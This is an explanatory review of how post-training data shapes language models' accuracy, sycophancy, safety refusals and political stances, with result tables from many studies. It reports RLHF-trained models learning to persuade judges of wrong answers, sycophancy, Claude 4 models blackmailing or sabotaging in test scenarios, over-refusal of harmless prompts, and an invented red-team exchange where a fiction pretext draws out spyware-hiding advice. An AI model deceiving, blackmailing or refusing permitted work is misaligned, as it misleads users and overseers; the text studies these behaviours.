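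In one experiment, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model wrote biographies with and without retrieved documents to consult. Training on the biographies written with documents reduced accuracy, even though those biographies were far more accurate than the ones written without them.

| Model | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
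| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, its own accurate biographies preferred to its own inaccurate ones | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies written with documents preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The difference between the two SFT models is small, but the difference between the two DPO models is very large. DPO probably taught the model in the last row to write the kind of specific detail that the documents had supplied. Without the documents, the model had to invent that detail. So comparison data can also introduce unfamiliar facts, and training on a preferred answer can make a model less accurate even when that answer is more accurate than the rejected one.

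Lin and colleagues then turned to general instructions, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3,200 OpenAssistant examples. SFT on the human answers gave a FActScore of 44.7 on biographies, compared with 53.1 for the base model when given five example biographies. They also tried an alternative, using a model to separate instructions that need factual answers, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. They kept the human answers to the instructions that don't need facts and replaced the others with answers from the base model.

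This raised the biography score to 49.5 without making the model less helpful, as the new model won 51.2% of comparisons with the one trained only on human answers. Using the base model's answers for every instruction was slightly worse on both measures. But on one of the other two factual tests, the method shortened the answers without raising the share of correct claims.

These results make it harder to choose between human and model writers, because a person and a strong teacher model can both write accurate answers that contain facts the student lacks. This may be one reason LLaMA's factual scores fell when Gudibande and colleagues trained it to imitate ChatGPT. Training the student on its own answers avoids this problem, but those answers repeat its existing errors and can't make it more knowledgeable.

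### InstructGPT's mixed record

InstructGPT's results differ between OpenAI's two measures of truthfulness, TruthfulQA and made-up information on closed tasks (such as summarising a supplied article). Ouyang and colleagues emphasise the improvement over GPT-3, but the figures OpenAI published with its announcement, which combine results from models of different sizes, also show the SFT model separately.

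| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on closed tasks (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

On closed tasks, the SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT. Demonstrations produced all of the improvement on these tasks, and RLHF reversed part of it. (Ouyang and colleagues put InstructGPT's rate at 21%, which is still higher than the SFT model's.) On TruthfulQA, all of the improvement came from RLHF.

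The SFT model's low rate may partly reflect its short answers, which give it fewer chances to make things up. In a separate test of toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that its answers could be very short or degenerate. The labellers' priorities may also have mattered, since they put helpfulness above truthfulness when ranking training answers. The reward model also had few closed tasks to learn from, since summaries, questions about a supplied text and extraction made up less than 9% of customers' prompts.

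TruthfulQA counts an answer such as "I have no comment" as truthful, so researchers also count how many answers are both truthful and informative. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained six example questions and answers. Specially trained models judged the responses.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
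| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| PPO | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT (PPO with pretraining text mixed in) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model avoided falsehoods mostly by giving uninformative answers, while PPO made it more truthful and informative. Human judges found a smaller improvement, which Ouyang and colleagues call "small but significant". The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

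RLHF also taught InstructGPT habits that resemble good judgement, such as unnecessary hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happened because they had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, so the reward model may have learned to favour cautious wording even where the answer is obvious. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT replied that some experts believe it helps the brain leave its altered state. It added that there was no hard evidence for this, but didn't point out that the question was absurd. The researchers attribute this to the scarcity of false premises in its training prompts.

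### When wrong answers become more convincing

A reward model trained on people's judgements can reward answers whose errors people don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested whether models learn to exploit this under ordinary RLHF. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answer to a question about a long text was correct, or whether a program it had written worked. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to argue better for wrong answers because this raised the reward, although nobody had trained them to deceive.

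The researchers then replaced the learned reward with one that a model earned only by choosing the correct answer or writing a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the reward didn't depend on the model's explanations, so they were often unconvincing and judges tended to say they were unsure. Approval is therefore a poor measure of truthfulness, because people can approve of wrong answers and doubt right ones. A reward for correctness removes the incentive to persuade people of falsehoods, but it doesn't teach a model to help them recognise a right answer.

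### Sycophancy in people's choices

People may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) looks for this preference in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons. The researchers described each pair of answers with 23 features, including whether an answer matches the user's beliefs, and used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the others stay the same. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people chose.

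Preferring an answer that agrees with the user isn't always a mistake, because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) takes this into account in a new analysis of three comparison datasets, HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. Many of the largest differences occurred where agreement was appropriate. Comparison data therefore seems to reward flattery only in some situations.

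Even a limited bias can cause trouble if developers give it more weight. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, a few days after releasing it, because the model had become noticeably more flattering and agreeable. OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI didn't test specifically for sycophancy before release, and its other evaluations and trials with users looked good. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, but the case shows that users can like individual replies from a model whose overall behaviour is bad for them, and that approval ratings won't reveal the problem.

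### How sycophancy develops during training

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on comparison data, but few had measured it before and after each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did so in November for three small open models, using three tests:

- SycEval starts with maths and medical questions. When the model answers correctly, a simulated user objects with increasingly forceful arguments, and the test records how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
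- The opinion test gives the model a user's background and beliefs, then asks it to choose between two positions on philosophy, politics or language technology. Agreeing half the time would be neutral.
- ELEPHANT measures social sycophancy, such as validating users' feelings, avoiding direct guidance, and accepting doubtful assumptions in requests for advice.

Each cell in the table gives the sycophancy rate, in percent, of the base model, the model after SFT, the model after preference optimisation, and the final model.

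| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 65.9 / 53.4 / 48.0 / 42.6 | 78.4 / 60.5 / 63.8 / 67.9 | 59.0 / 50.9 / 45.1 / 45.7 |
| Opinions | 71.4 / 91.8 / 91.8 / 91.7 | 71.6 / 79.6 / 81.8 / 93.5 | 72.1 / 84.8 / 92.0 / 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | 41.2 / 76.6 / 74.2 / 74.5 | 52.9 / 83.9 / 87.9 / 86.8 | 47.5 / 74.5 / 73.7 / 74.0 |

The final sycophancy rates are high on all three tests, but preference optimisation isn't the main reason. It raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT caused most of the rise in social sycophancy, but on SycEval all three models gave in less often after SFT than before it. The largest late increase came from the last stage of Olmo 3's training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which raised its agreement with users' opinions by 11.7 points.

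Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that separates agreeing with a user from disagreeing. Adding this pattern to a model's activity could make SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 more sycophantic, but it worked only weakly in Olmo 3. They then measured how strongly each dataset triggered the pattern. SFT and comparison data scored about the same on average, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as comparison examples. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT sets, often ones that involved personas. High-scoring examples tended to contain cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so part of the score may reflect a warm tone rather than agreement.

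Human preferences may still explain part of the study's results. Models that had already been through preference training at large AI companies wrote much of the SFT data, so the demonstrations may have passed on sycophancy that began with comparisons. Preferred answers also triggered the pattern more strongly than rejected ones in all three model families. And the results for Olmo 3 are much milder than those in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, where its rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. The amount of sycophancy DPO adds evidently depends on which kind a test measures. Even so, a developer who removes flattery only from the comparisons will probably leave much of it in the model.

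### Rewarding accuracy and admitted ignorance

Comparison data can improve truthfulness when the judgements are based on fact-checking. Ordinary preference training often doesn't, partly because it favours longer answers. Lin and colleagues ran DPO on a Llama 2 70B model fine-tuned on human data, using the model's own judgements of how well answers followed instructions. The resulting model won 72.9% of comparisons with the SFT version, but its biographies averaged 35.0 wrong claims, up from 26.8, and only 24.6 correct claims, up from 21.1.

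FLAME therefore adds a second set of comparisons for factual requests. The model writes several answers, and software splits each one into claims and checks them against retrieved documents. The answer with the highest share of correct claims becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. The researchers drop pairs in which one answer follows the instruction much better than the other, so that the remaining pairs differ mainly in accuracy.

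| Training of Llama 2 70B | Win rate against ordinary SFT and DPO | Biography FActScore | Correct / wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO on factual comparisons only | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| FLAME's SFT and both kinds of comparison | 51.2% | 47.9 | 25.9 / 28.5 |

Training only on factual comparisons made the model less helpful, but training on both kinds of comparison improved accuracy without reducing helpfulness. The FLAME model tended to write less about little-known people, which is sensible when it has few facts about them. Even so, more than half of the claims in these biographies were wrong. The model itself wrote the preferred answers, so the method could teach it to be more selective but couldn't supply the missing facts.

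Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring answers discourages such restraint. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing can only help. They propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting a matching penalty for errors. For a confidence threshold t, a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then expects this score from answering:

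p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when p, the model's chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering and scores better by saying it doesn't know. The proposal is mainly about benchmarks, but the same arithmetic works for a training reward. Such a reward requires a way to check answers and a model whose confidence estimates are reasonably accurate.

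OpenAI's figures from September 2025 show that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they give wrong answers. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its older o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave wrong answers almost three times as often.

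Developers can use consistency training to target sycophancy without knowing which answer is true. They record the model's answer to a plain question, then add a cue that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's own guess. They then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to give its original answer to the changed question.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash became less sycophantic when it was trained to give the same answer however the user phrased a question. Because the model writes the training answers itself, it isn't trained on unfamiliar facts or to an older model's standards. But if its original answer was wrong, the method teaches it to repeat the error. The training also has to let the model change its answer when a user points out a real mistake.

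## Effects on safety

An accurate answer usually helps the user, but a safe one may have to withhold what the user asked for. Safety data therefore has to teach a model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A chatbot that refuses everything is harmless but useless, so the data also has to avoid causing over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

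### What a safety record looks like

This invented example shows how a request for help secretly reading a partner's messages might appear in each kind of data.

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | The request, with an answer to imitate: "I won't help you read her messages in secret. If something is worrying you, I can help you work out how to raise it with her." |
| Comparison | The same request. Answer A: the one above. Answer B: advice to install a tracking app while she is asleep. Judgement: A is safer. |
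| Conversation | A tester makes the request and the chatbot declines. The tester then claims to need it for a scene in a novel, and the chatbot explains how to hide the app. |

Researchers call this kind of testing red teaming. A red-team conversation shows where a model's refusals fail, but it ends with the kind of reply developers want to prevent. Before using the conversation for training, they have to write a better answer or have someone compare several replies.

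### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Anthropic collected comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness separately in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the study behind HH-RLHF. Crowd workers chatted with a model and saw two replies at each turn. In helpfulness chats, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In red-team chats, they tried to get the model to use abusive language or help with something like a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. In both kinds of chat, the conversation continued from the reply they picked.

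The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds, which used better models, added 74,000 for helpfulness but only 2,000 for red teaming. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

A reward model trained on only the helpfulness comparisons or only the harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other set, probably because the reply that does more of what the user wants is usually labelled better in a helpfulness chat and worse in a red-team chat. Training on both sets largely solved the problem, especially for large models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight in the loss reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Larger models are probably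 better at recognising which kind of request they have received.

The chatbots didn't always balance helpfulness and harmlessness, even when the reward model could judge both. Some early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The reply "I can't answer that" gets a high score on almost any red-team prompt, and a chatbot can learn when to give it more easily than it can learn to be useful.

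The collection method made this worse. Workers always continued red-team chats from the more harmful reply, so the chats deteriorated as they went on, and the data never included a good reply late in one. The model could learn what to avoid, but not "hostage negotiation", the researchers' term for explaining its objection and talking the user out of the plan. Using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning fixed part of the problem. The researchers recommend that other developers have workers continue from the better reply instead.

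### Two labels for each pair

In HH-RLHF, each comparison has one label, for whichever goal the chat was about. The annotators in *Safe RLHF* (2023) ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each answer as harmful or not. In the example about the partner's messages, B is more helpful in the narrow sense of doing what the user asked, and A is more harmless. With a single label, annotators have to weigh the two goals against each other, and the data doesn't record how they did it.

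*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger dataset of this kind from Peking University. It has 166,800 comparisons, some with separate labels and some with one overall label. People and AI models also sorted 265,000 answers by 19 kinds of harm and three levels of severity. Minor harm is brief and people recover from it without help, while severe harm often affects whole groups for a long time. Models wrote all the answers and most of the 44,600 prompts.

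Separate labels make it possible to treat safety as a limit instead of trading it against helpfulness. Developers train a reward model r on the helpfulness labels and a cost model c on the harm labels. In simplified form, reinforcement learning then has this goal:

maximise the average of r(x, y), while keeping the average of c(x, y) at or below 0

An ordinary reward model's scores have no natural zero, so a limit on them would be meaningless. Labels that mark each answer as harmful or harmless provide a zero point, because training pushes the cost above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones.

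Ji and colleagues tested both approaches on three models trained on Alpaca's demonstrations. The table shows how often each model beat its earlier version on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | One overall label: helpfulness / harmlessness | Separate labels: helpfulness / harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% |

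Separate labels gave better results on both goals for all three models, though the gain in harmlessness was tiny for the first. The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the training algorithm also differed: only the models with separate labels had a cost limit. Both datasets are still in use. For example, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used them for training data.

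### InstructGPT and toxic text

OpenAI's labellers put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for InstructGPT, and its toxicity results reflect this. Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue text from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and used software to score how toxic the continuations were. They gave the models no further instruction, an instruction to be respectful or an instruction to be biased. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models (lower is less toxic).

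| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful output, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for biased output. Training on comparisons had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

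The SFT model scored lower for toxicity than GPT-3 under every instruction, and labellers who read the continuations also judged it the least toxic. But they liked its continuations least and thought they followed least well from the openings. Its very short answers may partly explain the low toxicity, as they may its low rate of made-up information, so this result is weak evidence that ordinary demonstrations make a model safe. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3.

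### How many refusals a model needs

Demonstrations written for safety have a much clearer effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Alpaca's demonstrations alone. It gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand. They then mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety demonstrations into 20,000 examples from Alpaca. To make the safety demonstrations, they had GPT-3.5 turn questions from Anthropic's red-team data into instructions and write a safe answer to each, usually a refusal.

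Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the training set, were enough to reduce it substantially. The model's general ability hardly changed. ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of text-davinci-003 in 30% of cases without safety data, 34% with 500 examples and 33% with 2,000, and these differences are within the margin of error. Refusing, like holding a conversation, therefore seems learnable from a small amount of data, although LIMA's 13 refusals were evidently too few.

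When trained with 2,000 safety examples, the model showed exaggerated caution in more than half of its answers to 50 harmless prompts from XSTest. These prompts sound dangerous but aren't, such as questions about where to shoot a photo or how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless examples like these. A model can reduce its loss on refusals by declining any request that contains the word "kill", unless other demonstrations show it answering harmless questions that contain the word.

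The wording of the training requests mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, were more likely to obey harmful instructions, such as "write a guide to breaking into a house", than models trained on such instructions. The researchers also found that asking a model for its opinion is a poor test of safety. A model trained without safety data usually rejected a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but would write an argument for the same claim when told to.

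The study tested only direct requests, not the tricks that determined users try. Later fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, even when the data is ordinary and harmless.

### SFT, DPO and KTO compared

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) compared three training methods for making an 8-billion-parameter Southeast Asian version of Llama 3 safer in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore. They put posts from Singaporean forums into prompt templates and used 25,000 examples for each model. For unsafe prompts, GPT-4o wrote a refusal, which they paired with the model's own unsafe answer. For safe prompts, they kept the model's original answer.

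| Training | Unsafe prompts: toxic answers | Unsafe prompts: refusals | Safe prompts: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| SFT | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| SFT, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| SFT, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

SFT alone produced nearly all of the safety improvement, and adding KTO increased it slightly. DPO made the model refuse more than two thirds of safe prompts, probably because of the training data rather than the algorithm. DPO needs pairs of answers, and only the unsafe prompts had them, so the preferred answer in every pair was a refusal. KTO can learn from single answers, so it could also use the safe prompts. When Lim and colleagues removed those prompts, KTO caused just as much over-refusal as DPO. Developers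 who use DPO for safety should therefore include safe prompts for which a refusal is the rejected answer.

The toxicity figures are less reliable than the refusal figures. The SFT model refused 98.5% of unsafe prompts, yet software flagged 9.8% of its answers as toxic, so most of the flagged answers must have been refusals. Perhaps the software flagged them because they repeated offensive words from the prompt. The paper's abstract also reports a 99% reduction in toxicity, but the fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of about 83%.

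### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's early models were often evasive, and their safety depended on tens of thousands of human judgements that were hard to summarise or revise. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human judgements of harm with short written principles, 16 for each of the method's two steps. The method started with a chatbot trained with RLHF only to be helpful.

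In the first step, the chatbot writes its own safety demonstrations:

1. It answers a red-team prompt. In the paper's example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the chatbot recommends an app.
2. A prompt based on one of the principles asks it to criticise its answer. It points out that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another prompt asks it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
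4. It repeats the criticism and rewriting with other principles, for a total of four revisions.

The researchers had a model criticise and revise its own answers to 182,831 prompts, about three quarters of them written by a model. They then used SFT to train a base model on the revised answers and on ordinary helpful answers to another 135,296 prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often exaggerated or wrong, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without criticising them first.

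The second step replaces human comparisons of harm with a model's. The new SFT model writes two answers to each red-team prompt. Another model compares them using a principle, such as choosing the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers become the label, so a close comparison might be labeled 60/40 instead of as a clear win. Bai and colleagues combined these comparisons with human ones about helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

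After the first step, the model was safer than the helpful-only chatbot, but less safe than a chatbot trained with RLHF on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. After the second step, it was safer than both of those chatbots and had lost little helpfulness. It was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. With too much training, though, it became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

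The comparison with human labels wasn't quite fair. The crowd workers who tested the models were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. The workers who produced the older human data weren't told this and often rewarded evasion. Part of the new model's advantage may therefore come from clearer guidance on what a good refusal looks like, which human labellers could have followed too. But revising a principle takes much less work than collecting tens of thousands of new judgements. When the researchers found the model too accusatory, they rewrote some principles to discourage this, and its answers seemed to improve.

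### Training on reasons

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the final model learns only from the resulting answers and scores. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced by Guan and colleagues, also teaches the model to reason about its safety rules. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant written policy, and refers to that policy in its reasoning. Another model filters the results, and SFT then trains on both the reasoning and the answers, with the policy removed from the prompt. Reinforcement learning follows, with a judge that can see the policy. Self-Align also removed its principles before training, but unlike deliberative alignment, it deleted the model's "internal thoughts" too. Some unsafe behaviour remains after deliberative alignment. A follow-up, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), attributes this behaviour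 to the base model and uses that attribution to make answers safer without retraining.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps when the visible answer contains the reasons. It studied fictional scenarios in which a model works with software tools and could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did these things. Almost all their safety training had consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and the researchers think this gap was the main cause. In situations that the safety data didn't cover, the models relied on what they had learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about treacherous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

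They gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra SFT on several datasets and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with acceptable actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | about 85 million | about 1% |
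| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The model resisted the temptation in every example in the first two datasets. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers added instructions when generating the answers, such as being open about uncertainty and leaving final decisions to people, and removed those instructions before training. The results were similar when the datasets were the same size.

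This difference fits the way SFT works, since the model learns to imitate the tokens in example answers. An answer that explains why the model didn't sabotage a rival contains many more tokens about that reason than an answer that only completes the task.

The advice dataset is the most impressive because it differs so much from the test. In it, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the chatbot only gives advice. Success on a test that resembles the training data may not carry over to other situations. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment.

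These experiments don't prove that the reasons made the difference. The added instructions also encouraged openness and respect for rules. Most of the advice dataset's effect came from a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the explanations. The safest conclusion is that an answer can make the right choice and still be poor training data.

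Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on model-written documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In tests on a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than chats with the same information. The researchers suspect that chats full of unfamiliar facts can teach an assistant to make things up, much as Gekhman and colleagues found with short factual questions.

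Li and colleagues' model-spec midtraining, another method from 2026, has a similar aim. Before the usual post-training, it trains a model on synthetic material about the model's specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. Liu and colleagues cite this work among several studies in which early training on synthetic data made models more robustly aligned.

Kutasov and colleagues also made safety training more varied by adding descriptions of software tools and more complicated system messages to chat-based reinforcement learning. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model's behaviour in the test scenarios improved faster. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used several of these methods, scored 0% on the misbehaviour tests. The researchers say they can't rule out harmful actions in situations they haven't tested.

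Training a model to have a good character can also backfire. Liu and colleagues cite research in which making models more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give bad advice.

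## Where a chatbot's values come from

Most people agree that a chatbot shouldn't blackmail anyone, but they disagree about abortion and immigration. A chatbot asked about these issues has to take a side, stay neutral or decline to answer. Developers rarely choose training data with such questions in mind, but the data still affects the answers.

### How stances change during training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured this at many points during post-training. They took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people from 75 countries. One question is whether to "close the gates and stop immigration".

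At each point, the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. Averaging over a topic gives three numbers that add up to one. The drift for a stance s is the change in its number:

drift(s) = v_after(s) − v_before(s)

For instance, if support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the drift is +0.15. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

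The researchers started with Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and used supervised fine-tuning to train them on either WildChat's real conversations or Alpaca's model-written examples. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's share of neutral responses by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came within the first 9% of training. The researchers saved the model only about a dozen times, so they could not have detected the change much earlier. Alpaca hardly changed the neutral share but raised the supportive share by 0.15.

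The datasets themselves differ in the same way. Among examples that resembled the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Of 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced account. Much of the measured neutrality is therefore a chatbot declining to discuss the subject.

### Whether comparisons change them

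Bhatia and colleagues next trained the tuned models on comparisons from UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model. SimPO's loss is:

L = −log σ((β / |y_w|) log π(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π(y_l | x) − γ)

It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers, and γ is the margin by which the preferred answer should score higher. Once the difference is well past that margin, the pair has little further effect on training.

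The researchers conclude that preference optimisation causes "minimal to no value drift", but their results for UltraFeedback are less clear. Each cell gives the change in support, neutrality and opposition, in that order.

| Algorithm | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change action |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 / −0.05 / +0.01 | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.20 / −0.18 / −0.01 |
| DPO | +0.07 / −0.13 / +0.06 | +0.02 / −0.12 / +0.10 | +0.01 / −0.10 / +0.10 |
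| SimPO | +0.11 / −0.10 / 0.00 | +0.18 / −0.17 / −0.01 | +0.27 / −0.24 / −0.03 |

A shift of 0.27 is too large to call minimal. On immigration, SimPO raised support by 0.18, which is more than SFT on Alpaca did. All three algorithms also made the models less neutral on every topic. SFT may still matter more, but it had advantages in this experiment. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples, while each preference dataset supplied about 61,000 pairs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was 40 times as high for SFT as for PPO and SimPO.

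Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a small value gap between the preferred and rejected answers, which express much the same values in most pairs. They estimated the stance of both answers in each pair from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and in most pairs the stances differed very little. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and writing style. If both answers support immigration, comparing them can't teach a model to support or oppose it.

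To test this explanation, they built comparisons with a large value gap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered 9,453 prompts twice, once supporting a position and once opposing it. The supporting answer was always preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how much each algorithm raised the preferred stance in the 3-billion-parameter Llama tuned on WildChat. The last column averages the paper's results over all 11 topics.

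| Algorithm | Immigration: support preferred / opposition preferred | Abortion: support preferred / opposition preferred | All topics: support preferred / opposition preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.53 / +0.46 | +0.84 / +0.90 | +0.42 / +0.49 |
| SimPO | +0.15 / +0.02 | +0.43 / 0.00 | +0.17 / +0.01 |
| PPO | 0.00 / +0.08 | −0.01 / +0.01 | 0.00 / +0.05 |

These results support the idea of a value gap. Training with DPO on pairs that clearly differed in values could turn a mostly neutral model into a strong supporter or opponent of abortion. Comparisons can therefore change a model's values, but the responses paired in the usual datasets differ little in the values they express.

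The study's findings about the algorithms are much less certain. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the reference model, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger drifts. But they ran DPO with a learning rate 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain a good part of DPO's larger effect. PPO also had a large effect on models tuned on Alpaca, raising opposition by an average of 0.36 when the comparisons favored it, compared with 0.27 for DPO. (The paper prints identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models tuned on Alpaca, so at least one set is probably a mistake.) PPO may have had less effect on models tuned on WildChat because it can only reward answers the model writes, and a model that learned from WildChat to avoid taking sides writes few opposing answers.

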